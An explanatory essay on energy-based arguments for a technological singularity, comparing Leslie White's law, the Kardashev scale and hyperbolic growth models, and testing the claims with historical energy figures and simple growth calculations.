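# Energy-based arguments for a technological singularity

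## The claim, its terms and two kinds of growth

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology improves so fast that it transforms human life within a few years. Most recent discussion focuses on artificial intelligence (AI) and the possibility of machines that design better machines. Proponents of an older argument, based on energy, hold that societies advance by capturing more energy from their surroundings and wasting less of it, and that each advance helps them capture still more. The American historian Henry Adams made a version of this argument in 1904, using the world's coal output to measure progress. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) recounts his later prediction that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

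The argument rests on three premises, and a reader can accept some of them without the others:

1. Energy use drives progress.
2. Progress in turn raises energy capture, or the efficiency with which people use energy.
3. This feedback is strong enough to produce a singularity.

Few people would dispute that civilisation needs energy from outside the human body. The futurist José Cordeiro, in a report for the Lifeboat Foundation, traces this dependence back to fire, which let early humans cook a wider range of food and live in colder climates. But the claim that energy *drives* progress is stronger than the claim that progress needs it. Civilisation also needs oxygen, for example, but oxygen doesn't explain the industrial revolution. LePoire makes a more cautious claim in *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, saying that rising energy flow "seemed to be required" for greater complexity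 in the past and that whether this will continue is an open question.

The claim that progress in turn increases the energy supply is easier to accept. Steam engines drained coal mines, and the cheaper coal fuelled more steam engines. But such a feedback can be real and still too weak to produce anything like a singularity. Cordeiro's *Energy Singularity* addresses this gap with an analogy to information technology, which has improved at an accelerating pace. Energy might do the same, it argues, once better storage and "smart" distribution create an "Enernet" that makes power abundant and almost free, as the internet did for bandwidth. Humanity could then control all the energy available on the planet, perhaps within the next century, which would make it a Type I civilisation on the Kardashev scale, a ranking of civilisations by the power they command. Whether the analogy holds depends on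 some distinctions about energy.

### Energy, power and efficiency

Physicists measure energy in joules and power, the rate at which energy flows, in watts. One watt is one joule per second. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at 600 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). That is an average of about 19 terawatts, or 19 trillion watts, over the year. The Energy Institute counts only commercially traded fuels, which leaves out gathered firewood, for example. Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026) reports a higher total of 655 exajoules from the International Energy Agency (IEA). That is nearly 21 terawatts, so 20 terawatts is a fair round figure.

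The Energy Institute's total works out to about 2.3 kilowatts per person, while a human body runs on roughly 100 watts. Supply per person varies widely and is about 8.6 kilowatts in the United States but 0.85 in India. Between 2015 and 2025 the world total grew by 1.4% a year but supply per person grew by only 0.4%, so most of the growth came from population growth. An argument that energy makes each person more capable should therefore use the per-person rate.

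Conversion efficiency is the share of captured energy that ends up as useful work. Two-thirds of the world's energy supply is now wasted as heat, according to the Energy Institute's review, which leaves an efficiency of about one-third. Since efficiency cannot exceed 1, perfect conversion would triple the useful work from today's supply, and any further increase would require capturing more energy.

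Computing efficiency, measured in operations per joule, has a far higher limit. *Energy requirements of the singularity*, by the futures researcher Anders Sandberg, cites Koomey's law, a historical trend in which operations per joule double about every 1.57 years. At that pace, efficiency triples in two and a half years. This weakens Cordeiro's analogy. Bandwidth and computation became so cheap partly because engineers kept finding ways to do more with each joule, and electric motors and furnaces have far less room for improvement.

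### Which singularity?

Writers use "singularity" in several senses, three of which matter most for the energy argument. *Accelerating change* means that technology improves faster and faster, without a breaking point. An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid rise in AI capability in which AI systems do the improving, an idea the mathematician I. J. Good set out in 1965. A *finite-time singularity* is a mathematical property of a formula in which the quantity described becomes infinite at a definite date.

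The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) objected to the habit of treating such ideas as one. He distinguished three schools, which were accelerating change, the intelligence explosion and the "event horizon", the view that nobody can predict what minds smarter than ours will do. The three support one another in their mild forms but conflict in their strong forms. Anyone who extends today's smooth trend in computing to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes that the future remains predictable and that the smarter minds would not speed up the trend. The same confusion can arise with energy arguments. A smoothly rising curve of energy use is some evidence for accelerating change, but almost none for an intelligence explosion.

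*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of the term from the literature. In a later essay, Sandberg examined how much energy each would require. The table groups the three that concern machine intelligence because the answer is the same for all of them.

| Meaning of "singularity" | What happens | Energy it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster | More, unless efficiency grows faster still |
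| Self-improving technology, intelligence explosion, superintelligence | Machines improve machines or surpass human minds | Unknown |
| Prediction horizon | The future becomes impossible to foresee | None in particular |
| Phase transition | Society reorganises itself, for instance into a "global brain" | Possibly a large fixed amount, possibly none in particular |
| Complexity disaster | Growth causes crises that follow each other ever faster | Rapidly more, which is what causes the crises |
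| Inflection point | Progress passes its fastest moment and starts to slow | May coincide with a peak in energy use, but need not |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress becomes infinite | Physically impossible |

The phase-transition row uses an analogy from physics. Melting ice absorbs a fixed amount of heat before it becomes water, and a society might likewise need a fixed input of energy to settle into a new order, though some other physical transitions need no such input. Infinite progress is impossible because a given mass and volume can hold only a finite amount of information, and a civilisation that expands no faster than light can reach only a finite amount of matter by any given date.

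Machine intelligence is the most uncertain case. Superintelligence could need little energy if it depends mainly on clever insights, or a great deal if it takes an enormous computing project. Sandberg allows for a "quiet singularity" in which advanced thinking uses little energy. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes one route to something similar, an explosion driven by better software alone, without needing better chips or new chip factories. Such a singularity could happen while world energy use stayed flat.

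Recent experience so far points the other way. When Sandberg wrote the essay, computing capacity and operations per joule were growing at nearly the same pace, so computing's total energy use was barely changing. Capacity has since grown faster than efficiency. Data centres accounted for half of the growth in United States electricity use in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026).

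### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

The feedback premise is in the end a claim about the shape of a curve. Let x be the quantity that grows, say the world's energy supply, and let dx/dt be the speed at which it grows. Suppose that society puts a fixed share of its energy into building more supply, and that each joule it invests brings the same return as before. Then growth is proportional to size:

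dx/dt = ax, which gives x(t) = x₀e^(at)

Here x₀ is the starting value and a is the growth rate. This is exponential growth, so the percentage growth rate is constant, x doubles every (ln 2)/a years, and x is finite at every date.

Now suppose that the return on each joule also rises in proportion to the supply, perhaps because a society with more energy invents better equipment faster. The size of x then counts twice:

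dx/dt = ax², which gives x(t) = x₀/(1 − ax₀t)

Dividing both sides of the equation by x² and integrating gives 1/x₀ − 1/x = at, which rearranges to x = x₀/(1 − ax₀t). The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(ax₀), when x becomes infinite. This is hyperbolic growth, and that date is its finite-time singularity.

If an exponential and a hyperbola both start growing at 2% a year, the exponential doubles about every 35 years forever, while the hyperbola becomes infinite after 1/0.02 = 50 years. The hyperbola's first doubling takes 25 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so the infinite series of doubling times adds up to exactly 50 years.

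| Years elapsed | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Hyperbolic growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2% |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 2.5% |
| 25 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 4% |
| 40 | 2.23 | 5.00 | 10% |
| 49 | 2.66 | 50.00 | 100% |
| 50 | 2.72 | infinite | infinite |

After ten years the two curves differ by about 2%, less than the error in most historical estimates, so a short stretch of data cannot show which curve a society is on.

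The exponent need not be exactly 2, because any r above 1 in dx/dt = kx^r leads to a singularity. It takes 1/((r − 1)g) years, where g is the starting annual growth rate. At 2% a year, an r of 1.5 puts the date 100 years away and an r of 1.1 puts it 500 years away. So for the singularity to fall within a period worth forecasting, returns have to increase substantially and keep doing so.

Models with this structure are common. Sandberg describes one by the economist Michael Kremer, in which a larger population produces more inventions, and the inventions allow a larger population to feed itself. Population growth is then proportional to the square of population. Sandberg concludes that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth. This is a result about equations, and whether energy systems have increasing returns is an empirical question. Recent data give little support for increasing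 returns. The Energy Institute reports that world energy demand has grown six-fold in 75 years, an average of about 2.4% a year, but that supply grew by 1.4% a year in the last decade. If growth were hyperbolic, the rate should have risen as the total did.

Growth can also accelerate without ever becoming infinite. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of dx/dt = x log x, which outgrows every exponential but stays finite at every date. More importantly, Ord points out that if every trip around a feedback loop takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of trips fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. A true singularity therefore requires the duration of the loop to shrink towards zero quickly enough. For example, if monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising by ten percentage points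 a month, the curve would never become infinite.

Ord is writing about AI, but the same reasoning applies to energy, where the feedback loop depends on mines, factories and power stations that take months or years to build. An energy curve cannot reach infinity, and Ord doubts that anyone working on intelligence explosions expects infinity either. The defensible claim is that a hyperbola might fit some long stretch of history better than an exponential does, until something outside the formula changes the trend.

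### Cause, measure or limit

The first premise requires energy to be a cause of progress, and a curve of the right shape is not enough to show that. If energy is a cause, extra energy should speed progress up even when knowledge, labour and capital stay the same, and a shortage should slow it down. Historical curves in which energy and wealth rise together cannot establish that energy is a cause, because wealthy people also buy more energy.

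Energy might instead be a *measure* of progress, as mercury in a thermometer measures heat without producing it. The Kardashev scale uses energy in this way, and so, in part, does the anthropologist Leslie White's law, which links cultural evolution to energy per person and the efficiency of its use. Such a measure can be useful whether or not energy causes progress, but it can also fail. Energy supply per person in the United States fell from 281 gigajoules in 2015 to 270 in 2025. If energy per person were the only measure of progress, this would count as a decline in American technology, even though ChatGPT was developed there during that decade.

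Energy can also limit the speed of growth. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) treats it as one of the resources, along with computing power, data and capital, that constrain how fast an AI system can improve. Evidence that energy limits AI is not evidence that energy causes it to improve. A data centre that is idle because it has no grid connection shows that AI needs power, but power alone would not make the AI any better, and once the centre was connected, something else would limit it. An energy limit also counts against a sudden singularity. A process limited by energy can grow only as fast as its energy supply, unless it becomes more efficient or takes power from other users, and the world's total energy supply grew by 1.7% in 2025.

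## White's law: culture as energy times efficiency

The American anthropologist Leslie White treated energy as both the cause and the measure of human progress. He set out the idea in a 1943 article, "Energy and the Evolution of Culture", and developed it in two books, *The Science of Culture* (1949) and *The Evolution of Culture* (1959). Turnbull (2021), in *Energy, history, and the humanities*, traces the idea that energy determines history back to the philosopher Herbert Spencer in the 1860s and the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald around 1900. But White was the first social scientist to develop it into a full theory, according to the encyclopedia article *Culture and Energy Usage*.

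White's law holds that culture advances when people harness more energy per head each year, or put that energy to work more efficiently, "other factors remaining constant". White condensed this into a formula:

E × T → C

E is the energy people harness per person per year, including the energy in their food. T is the efficiency of the tools with which they use it. C is the degree of cultural development, which White measured in 1949 by the goods and services per person that serve human needs. "Culture" here has the anthropologist's broad sense of everything people learn from one another, from ploughs to religions. White meant the culture of humanity as a whole, not any particular people's.

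For example, a society that harnesses 20 gigajoules per person per year and turns a tenth of it into useful work gets 2 gigajoules of work per person. It can double that by harnessing 40 gigajoules or by raising its efficiency to a fifth. Many writers replace White's arrow with an equals sign, which loses his claim that energy and tools *produce* culture.

### Technology first, ideas last

White divided culture into three layers: technology, social organisation and ideas. He argued that technology determines the form of society, and that technology and society together determine what people believe. In his view, herders, farmers and factory workers hold different philosophies because they make their living with different tools. In *Xenology*, a book about how extraterrestrial civilisations might work, Freitas (1979) draws these layers as a pyramid resting on energy and applies it to any intelligent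 species.

White accepted that society also influences technology. Governments can restrict a technology, and religions can discourage it. But he insisted that "to condition is one thing; to determine, quite another". In his view, a law might delay railways but could not decide what kind of society they eventually bring. He also thought that people choose neither their energy technology nor, through it, their culture, because new technology comes from pressures that nobody controls, such as a changing environment, a growing population or contact with other cultures.

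Some history fits this order of causes. *Culture and Energy Usage* cites the historian Lynn White (a different White), who credited the stirrup with the rise of feudalism in Europe. Stirrups let a rider put far more force behind a spear without falling off. Warfare on horseback then became too expensive for ordinary farmers, and a class of landed knights emerged. Other historians have disputed that account. American railways are a less contentious case. Their owners dominated politics around 1900 but lost much of that power when cars, trucks and public roads gave people another way to travel.

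Other cases fit the law badly. The same article describes three farming peoples of precolonial Africa, the Bemba, the Tonga and the Chokwe, who all increased their available energy by acquiring slaves. The Bemba mainly traded them, the Tonga put them to work around the homestead, and the Chokwe used them as porters and trade goods. The extra energy was of the same kind in all three societies, so something else determined how people used it. More recently, Denmark rejected nuclear power and built wind turbines while France and Japan expanded their nuclear output. White could fairly answer that his law concerns how much energy people harness, and that all three countries harness a great deal, but the law then leaves a lot of social life unexplained.

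### From muscle to fuels

White described human history as a series of jumps in energy use. For most of our existence, people had little more than their own muscles. The encyclopedia article *Animal and Human Energy* puts the energy use of early humans at about 2,000 kilocalories a day (roughly 100 watts) from food, and about 4,000 (roughly 200 watts) once they had fire.

Farming and herding came next, letting people control the solar energy that plants store instead of collecting whatever grew wild. White believed this advanced culture quickly, producing cities, states and writing within a few thousand years. In his account, progress then slowed and stayed slow until people began burning coal in engines.

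Smil (2004), in *World History and Energy*, gives figures for the most powerful machine or animal of each period, which allow a rough check of this account.

| White's stage | Most powerful source of sustained work | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Muscle | Human adult | under 100 watts |
| Farming and herding | Draft ox, early antiquity | about 300 watts |
| Plateau | Largest Roman waterwheel | 2 kilowatts |
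| Plateau | Waterwheel, year 1000 | 5 kilowatts |
| Plateau | Waterwheel, 1700 | 8 kilowatts |
| Fuels | Watt's steam engine, 1800 | 100 kilowatts |
| Fuels | Steam or water turbine, 1900 | 10 megawatts |
| Fuels | Largest steam turbine, 20th century | 1.5 gigawatts |

The largest machines grew only fourfold between Roman times and 1700, then more than twelvefold in the next hundred years. So the plateau was real, at least for machines, though not quite flat. Medieval Europeans bred and harnessed stronger draft animals, and the late eleventh-century Domesday Book lists 5,624 water mills in southern and eastern England.

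The farming stage fits White's law less well. Smil reports that as people took up farming, they got back less food energy for each unit of energy they spent producing it. Digging up wild tubers in the right season could return 40 times the energy spent. Farming did raise the energy available per hectare. Most foragers lived at densities near or well below one person per ten square kilometres, while the earliest settled farmers of Egypt and Mesopotamia reached 100 to 200 people per square kilometre. *Animal and Human Energy* describes a working hypothesis among anthropologists that fits these figures better, in which better tools made populations larger and denser, and people then had to invent new forms of social organisation to cope. In that account, energy still affects culture by making populations denser, but energy per person need not rise.

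White blamed the stall in progress on the social order that farming had created. In the ancient states a ruling class took most of what farmers grew beyond their own needs. Farmers had no reason to produce more because they would not keep it, and rulers could get more by squeezing the farmers harder, without improving any tools. Rome offers some support for this, since Smil thinks that cheap slave labour limited the use of waterwheels there even though the Romans knew how to build them. White concluded that a society stuck in this way advances again only when it taps a new source of energy large enough to break up the old order.

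Coal was such a source, as British ironmaking shows. In the 1720s Britain smelted nearly 20,000 tons of iron a year with charcoal, which required at least 1,100 square kilometres of managed woodland. At that rate, smelting a million tons a year would have required woodland covering a quarter or more of the British Isles. To make that much iron from the existing woodland, smelters would have had to use one-fiftieth as much wood per ton. Instead they switched to coke, which is made from coal. From the mid-1830s Britain smelted more than a million tons a year while some of its forests grew back.

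White expected atomic energy to open another stage. When he published *The Science of Culture*, four years after Hiroshima, atomic energy was still used mainly in bombs, and he thought it could either raise culture to new heights or wreck civilisation. So far it has done neither. *Culture and Energy Usage* puts nuclear power at about 5% of the world's energy half a century later, and describes the security measures and public opposition it brought. This is consistent with White's theory, since he allowed that a social order may hold a technology back. But if society can hold back the next source of energy for that long, the theory is not much use for forecasting.

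### Why energy comes before tools

Energy and efficiency have equal roles in White's formula, but he called energy "the primary and basic" factor and tools merely the means of using it. He argued that a tool does nothing without energy to move it, and that a society with more energy goes on to make better tools. Neither point is decisive, because energy also does nothing useful without a tool, and better tools also help people harness more energy.

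The limit on efficiency is a better reason for the ranking. Suppose a society harnesses 100 gigajoules per person and converts 40% of it into useful work. Perfect conversion would give it 2.5 times as much useful work, so to get ten times as much, it would have to harness at least four times as much energy. If energy per person stayed constant, useful work per person could grow by 2% a year for only about 46 years before efficiency reached 100%.

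The world's energy efficiency is now about one-third, and its energy supply per person grew by 0.4% a year between 2015 and 2025. If supply kept growing at that rate, efficiency would have to rise by about 1.6% a year for useful work per person to grow by 2% a year. Efficiency would then reach its 100% limit in about 70 years.

The practical ceiling is lower than 100%. Any engine that turns heat into work must release some of the heat at a lower temperature, and the two temperatures determine the largest share it can convert. A power station that heats steam to 600°C and releases heat at 30°C cannot convert more than about 65%, however well engineers build it. Starting from 40%, its efficiency could rise by a factor of only 1.6. Hydroelectric plants are not subject to this limit because they do not run on heat.

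Both of White's factors rose during the twentieth century, and energy per person probably rose more than efficiency. Smil reports that commercial energy per person (White's E) rose 4.3 times between 1900 and 2000, from 14 to about 60 gigajoules, while population grew from 1.6 to 6.1 billion. Total commercial energy therefore rose about 16 times. He estimates that useful energy rose at least 25 times, so efficiency (White's T) improved by a factor of about 1.5 or more. These figures leave out firewood, much of which people burned in open fires that wasted more than 90% of the heat. Counting it would make the rise in E smaller and the rise in T larger, though E would probably still have risen more.

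T can exceed 1 if it is defined more loosely, as goods or services per joule. White wrote about the efficiency of tools, and a steel axe fells more trees than a stone one with the same muscle power. A heat pump can deliver three joules of heat for each joule of electricity because it moves heat from outdoors instead of making it, and computing has improved by far larger factors. A defender of White could therefore argue that efficiency still has a lot of room to improve. But trees felled, rooms heated and sums calculated have no common unit, so nobody can put a single number on T without deciding how much each service is worth.

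### Is the law true, and could it be false?

If C means useful energy per person, E × T equals C by definition, so the law would be true in every possible society and therefore uninformative. White avoided this by measuring C in goods and services, which a historian can in principle count without measuring energy. The law is then an empirical claim, but only if the historian also measures T separately.

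Smil puts energy use per person in 2000 at 340 gigajoules in the United States and 170 in Japan. For the law to hold, Americans must have had twice as many goods and services, or the Japanese must have used energy more efficiently, or some mixture of the two. One could check each of these. But if a defender of the law explains any gap by saying that Japan's tools "must have been" better, no evidence could count against the law.

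Smil lists cases that he thinks energy cannot explain. The cave paintings at Altamira are no less elegant than the bulls Picasso drew nearly 15,000 years later. Americans wrote their constitution while they were still burning wood, and the Soviet Union was the world's largest producer of oil and gas while its citizens lived in fear. The paintings do not count against White, because he separated the growth of culture from whether life was getting better or more beautiful. The political examples are a stronger objection, since he did claim that technology determines the form of society.

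White avoided this problem by speaking only of human culture in general. The anthropologist Richard N. Adams, who regarded himself as White's intellectual heir, made this explicit in 1975. He held that global energy use will inevitably grow as long as there is energy to harness, but that the path of any one society is much less predictable. The Soviet Union then no longer counts against the theory, but the theory also becomes hard to test, because there is only one humanity and nothing to compare it with. White's contemporary Julian Steward had already criticised him, in a review of *The Evolution of Culture*, for pushing universal principles too far.

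The phrase "other factors remaining constant" creates a similar difficulty. Laws in physics often carry this condition, and physicists can usually arrange for it to hold. Over thousands of years of history, however, population, climate, trade and government all change, and all affect what people produce. *Culture and Energy Usage* compares Ireland and New Zealand, which used similar amounts of fossil fuel per person in the 1970s. Commentators of the time described Ireland as stagnant and New Zealand as so well run that its only fault was dullness. If factors outside the formula can make that much difference, the formula is at best a partial account.

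Extra energy also seems to have less effect as energy use rises. Smil finds that measures such as infant mortality, life expectancy and the United Nations' Human Development Index improve quickly with energy use up to somewhere between 40 and 70 gigajoules per person per year, then more slowly, and hardly at all above 110. The world average is now about 73 gigajoules. This is weaker evidence against White than it looks, because the curves had to flatten eventually. The index cannot exceed 1 and infant mortality cannot fall below zero, while goods and services per person have no such limit.

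Historians of the industrial revolution have argued for over a century about whether energy use causes development or results from it. In 1963 Scientific American's *Energy* summarised the opposite view to White's, that heavy fuel use is a result of development and not a prerequisite for it. Turnbull recounts that Arnold Toynbee, who popularised the term "industrial revolution" in English in the 1880s, thought the decisive change was the acceptance of economic competition, with coal and iron as the medium of growth rather than its cause. In 1932 John Nef published evidence that English and Scottish coal output had grown rapidly much earlier, from an estimated 200,000 tons a year in 1560 to 3 million in 1710, half a century before Watt's steam engine. But Nef did not consider coal the original cause either. Without it, he wrote, industrial "expansion would have begun, but it could hardly have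 continued".

Nef's position seems the most plausible. He treats energy as a limit that growth eventually runs into and that a new fuel removes. Turnbull writes that the more careful energy historians came to see energy as having "conditioned rather than determined history". White had also distinguished conditioning from determining, but he gave the weaker role, conditioning, to society. The sociologist Fred Cottrell took the more modest view of energy's role in 1955, writing that available energy limits what people can do and influences what they will do.

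White's law concerns the energy people use, so a popular objection based on countries' energy resources fails. Smil notes that Iran, Nigeria and the Soviet Union had abundant energy resources and mismanaged their fortunes, while Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had almost none and prospered. But Japan imported and burned a great deal of energy. The comparison does show that trade and government decide who gets to use the world's fuel. Economists have tried to settle whether energy use drives growth in modern economies or the reverse, using statistical tests that White never attempted.

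### What a singularity would require

Even if White was right about all of this, a singularity would not follow, because his formula relates a level of energy use to a level of culture without specifying how fast either changes.

White did describe both halves of a feedback in words. More energy leads to better tools, and people use tools to harness more energy. Turning this into a forecast takes an equation for how fast energy use grows, and he never wrote one. A simple candidate is:

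dE/dt = k(E × T)^r

Here k is a constant and r describes how strongly culture feeds back into the energy supply. As with the growth equations in the previous section, only an r above 1 leads to a finite-time singularity.

Greater efficiency can speed this process up but cannot turn exponential growth into hyperbolic growth. Suppose energy use is growing by 2% a year and efficiency jumps from 40% to a perfect 100%. If r is 1, growth rises to 5% a year and stays there, so there is still no singularity. If r is 2, growth jumps to 12.5%, and the singularity moves from 50 years away to 8. The result depends almost entirely on r, and White's work does not give its value.

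To get from White's law to a singularity, then, one would have to add:

1. A measure of cultural development that does not already contain energy.
2. Evidence that r is above 1, and a reason to expect it to stay there.
3. A reason why each round of growth should take less time than the one before.
4. An explanation of why no social order will halt the process again.

White's own history is awkward for anyone who cites him in support of a singularity, because it contains a halt that lasted for thousands of years, and he thought another could happen. The history looks more like a staircase than a curve that keeps getting steeper. The ecologist Howard Odum, whose 1971 theory resembles White's in several ways, did make feedback central, but he was mostly interested in the kind that keeps a system stable. One of his examples was the hunting licence. Hunters' fees pay for the protection of game,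 and the authorities allow less hunting when animal numbers fall. He wanted similar controls on the use of fuel.

Anyone building such a model also has to choose between energy per person, which White used, and total energy. The two can diverge for a long time. Smil reports that China's population tripled between 1700 and 1900, to about 475 million, with no major new source of energy and no rise in the wood and straw each person burned. By White's measure, Chinese culture did not advance in those two centuries, although China's total energy capture roughly tripled.

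## The Kardashev scale and how it differs from White's law

The Soviet radio astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by their total power, the measure White set aside in favour of energy per person. He introduced the ranking in 1964 in "Transmission of Information by Extraterrestrial Civilizations". His problem was narrower than White's: he wanted to know how powerful a radio signal from another civilisation would have to be for astronomers on Earth to detect it. Writers on the singularity often cite his ranking alongside White's law as though the two men had found the same thing.

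### A scale for radio astronomers

A transmitter that broadcasts in every direction spreads its power over an ever larger sphere, so a listener twice as far away receives a quarter of the signal. To reach a 100-metre antenna 1,000 light years away, it needs about 10¹⁵ watts, or 50 times all the power humanity uses. A narrow beam needs far less, around 10 million watts if both sides have 300-metre antennas, but the sender has to know where to point it.

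Kardashev was interested in civilisations that could afford to broadcast to everyone. According to the Space.com article *The Kardashev scale*, he calculated how strong a signal from anywhere in the universe would have to be for the radio astronomers of his day to detect it, and he used the same figure as the threshold for a Type II civilisation. Nielsen (2014), in *What Kardashev Really Said*, quotes his definitions of all three types. Converted from ergs per second to watts, they are:

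| Type | Kardashev's description | Power in watts |
|---|---|---|
| I | Technology close to Earth's in 1964 | 4 × 10¹² |
| II | Able to harness the energy its own star radiates | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| III | Possesses energy on the scale of its own galaxy | 4 × 10³⁷ |

The Type I figure was Kardashev's estimate of what the whole world was using at the time. In his scheme, civilisations like ours listen for signals from Types II and III. Nielsen points out that the descriptions and the numbers don't always agree, because stars vary widely in brightness. A civilisation that used all the light from a red dwarf would fit the description of Type II but use far less than the Type II figure of 4 × 10²⁶ watts, which is roughly the Sun's output.

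Kardashev also estimated how long humanity would take to reach the higher types if its energy use grew by 1% a year. Type II has 10¹⁴ times the power of Type I, and Type III has 10²⁵ times as much, so the waiting times are:

ln(10¹⁴) / ln(1.01) ≈ 3,240 years

ln(10²⁵) / ln(1.01) ≈ 5,790 years

Kardashev estimated that humanity would reach Type II in 3,200 years and Type III in 5,800, cautiously assuming that energy use would grow 1% a year. Gurovich (2026), in *Kardashev's Conundrum*, notes that the same 1964 paper cites a projection of 3–4% a year for the following six decades. Time's *Space Mystery from Way Out* reported the higher rate but said that humanity would need "a few thousand years" to reach Type II. At 3–4% a year, it would take only about 800 to 1,100 years.

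### Sagan's index

Each of Kardashev's types has at least ten billion times the power of the one below. In 1973 the American astronomer Carl Sagan proposed decimal steps to fill the gaps. Type 1.0 would use 10¹⁶ watts, Type 1.1 ten times as much, and so on. Sagan still had radio in mind, because the passage Nielsen quotes refers to power used "for interstellar communication". Later writers apply the steps to all the power a civilisation uses and express them as a formula, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *2060*, give as:

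K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

Here P is power in watts. For humanity's 20 terawatts, log₁₀(2 × 10¹³) is 13.30, so K = 7.30/10 = 0.73.

Ventura (2026) warns in *The Kardashev Scale Doesn't Describe Aliens. It Describes Us* that humanity's index of 0.73 doesn't mean it is 73% of the way to Type I. Every 0.1 on the index is a tenfold increase in power. Twenty terawatts is only 0.2% of the 10¹⁶ watts that defines Type I, so humanity would have to multiply its power use by 500 to get there.

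Most published estimates put humanity close to 0.73 on the Kardashev scale. For example, *From Earthbound to Stars* (2025) gives about 0.72. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, get 0.67 from nearly the same power, 19.6 terawatts, because they set Type 2 at exactly the Sun's output and calculate lower values from there. They report that published values range from 0.55 to 0.76, depending on the definition.

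Whether humanity has already reached Type I also depends on the definition. Humanity passed Kardashev's figure decades ago and now uses five times as much. Sagan's threshold is 2,500 times Kardashev's, and many writers now attribute it to Kardashev, as *Toward Kardashev Type I* (Centauri Dreams, 2022) does. Others set the threshold higher still. The physicist Michio Kaku, whom Nielsen quotes, defines a Type I civilisation as one that uses all the sunlight striking its planet and can perhaps control earthquakes and the weather. Nielsen calls such ideas worthwhile but says none of them is in Kardashev's paper.

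The table gives the time humanity would need to reach each version from 20 terawatts at 2% growth a year. For Sagan's version, the time is ln(500)/ln(1.02) ≈ 314 years.

| Definition of Type I | Power in watts | Time away at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Kardashev: Earth in 1964 | 4 × 10¹² | Already passed |
| Sagan: round number | 10¹⁶ | About 310 years |
| Kaku: all sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | About 460 years |

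These sums ignore the waste heat that so much energy use would release.

### Three ideas that people confuse

White's law, the Kardashev scale and the energy-based argument for a singularity all concern energy and progress, but they differ on almost every point that matters for a forecast. Evidence for one is therefore not necessarily evidence for the others.

| | White's law | Kardashev scale | Energy-based singularity |
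|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Human culture | Any civilisation | The speed of technological progress |
| Energy counted | Per person | Total | Either, depending on the author |
| Does efficiency count? | Yes, as much as energy | No | Yes, because it strengthens the feedback |
| Claim about causes | Energy and tools produce culture | None | Energy speeds up progress, and progress raises energy capture |
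| Does a date follow? | No | Only if someone assumes a growth rate | Yes, if growth is hyperbolic |

If the world's population doubled while each person kept the same tools and used as much energy as before, K would rise by 0.03, but culture in White's sense would not advance. If the population instead halved and each survivor used twice as much energy, culture would advance greatly by White's measure, but K would stay the same. China between 1700 and 1900 resembles the first case, and its K would have risen by about 0.05.

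The 1964 scale sorts civilisations by the signals they could send, so it doesn't need to explain what made them powerful. Kardashev later gave a reason for growth in *On the Inevitability and the Possible Structures of Supercivilizations* (1985), arguing that civilisations always face problems that require ever more activity, and so are likely to end up building on a very large scale. This nearly reverses White's view that culture follows from energy, because Kardashev thought civilisations find energy in order to deal with their problems.

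Plotting K against time shows how the scale differs from a singularity. Because K is logarithmic, steady exponential growth in power use makes it rise in a straight line, with no year that stands out as a singularity. At 2% growth a year, K gains 0.00086 annually, so each step takes about 1,160 years, whether from Type 1 to Type 2 or from Type 2 to Type 3.

The hyperbola that starts at 2% growth and becomes infinite after 50 years looks very different on the same plot. Starting from 20 terawatts, it would reach Sagan's Type I about five weeks before the end of the 50 years and Type II about a third of a millisecond before the end. Light takes eight minutes to travel from the Sun to the Earth, so nobody could collect the Sun's output that quickly. Still, the example shows that evidence for a singularity would be K rising faster and faster, while a century of steady progress up the scale would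 be evidence against one.

### The "Energularity" and the date of Type I

Cordeiro's *The "Energularity"* is the most direct attempt to connect the scale to the singularity. It coins the word for the moment when humanity becomes a Type I civilisation, and compares that moment to the technological singularity and to the "Methuselarity" of the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, the point at which medicine adds more than a year to life expectancy every year.

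De Grey's Methuselarity is a threshold in a rate, and crossing it changes what happens next, because people's remaining years would then grow faster than they used them up. The Energularity is only a level of power use, so a civilisation growing at 2% a year would still be growing at 2% a year the day after it passed 10¹⁶ watts. Cordeiro would need to explain why reaching Type I makes further growth faster, but he offers no mechanism. He writes that the logarithmic scale "indicates a clear exponential growth", but a shrinking quantity can be plotted on a logarithmic scale too.

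Cordeiro's date is also optimistic. The essay gives "about a century" to reach Type I, and cites Kaku for one or two centuries. Zhang and colleagues calculate that energy use grew by 2.43% a year between 1965 and 2020. To reach 10¹⁶ watts in a hundred years, it would have to grow by an average of 6.4% a year. Cordeiro also describes Type I in one place as all the power the Earth receives from the Sun, and reaching that within a century would take growth of about 9.5% a year.

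Others have tried to estimate the date by extrapolating past data. The last column of this table gives the growth rate that would take humanity from 20 terawatts to 10¹⁶ watts by each date.

| Forecast | When humanity reaches Type I | Average growth needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cordeiro | In about a century | 6.4% a year |
| An earlier study that Zhang and colleagues cite | Mid-24th century | 1.9% a year |
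| Vidal and colleagues | Around 2500 | 1.3% a year |
| Zhang and colleagues | Perhaps not for millennia | 0.3% a year, if it takes two millennia |

The forecasts differ mainly because they extend different curves. The study with the mid-24th-century date fitted a straight line to past values of K, which assumes that power will grow by a constant percentage each year for more than 300 years. Zhang and colleagues objected to this and instead trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, on economic, population and climate data from 66 countries. They then forecast energy use from official projections of those variables.

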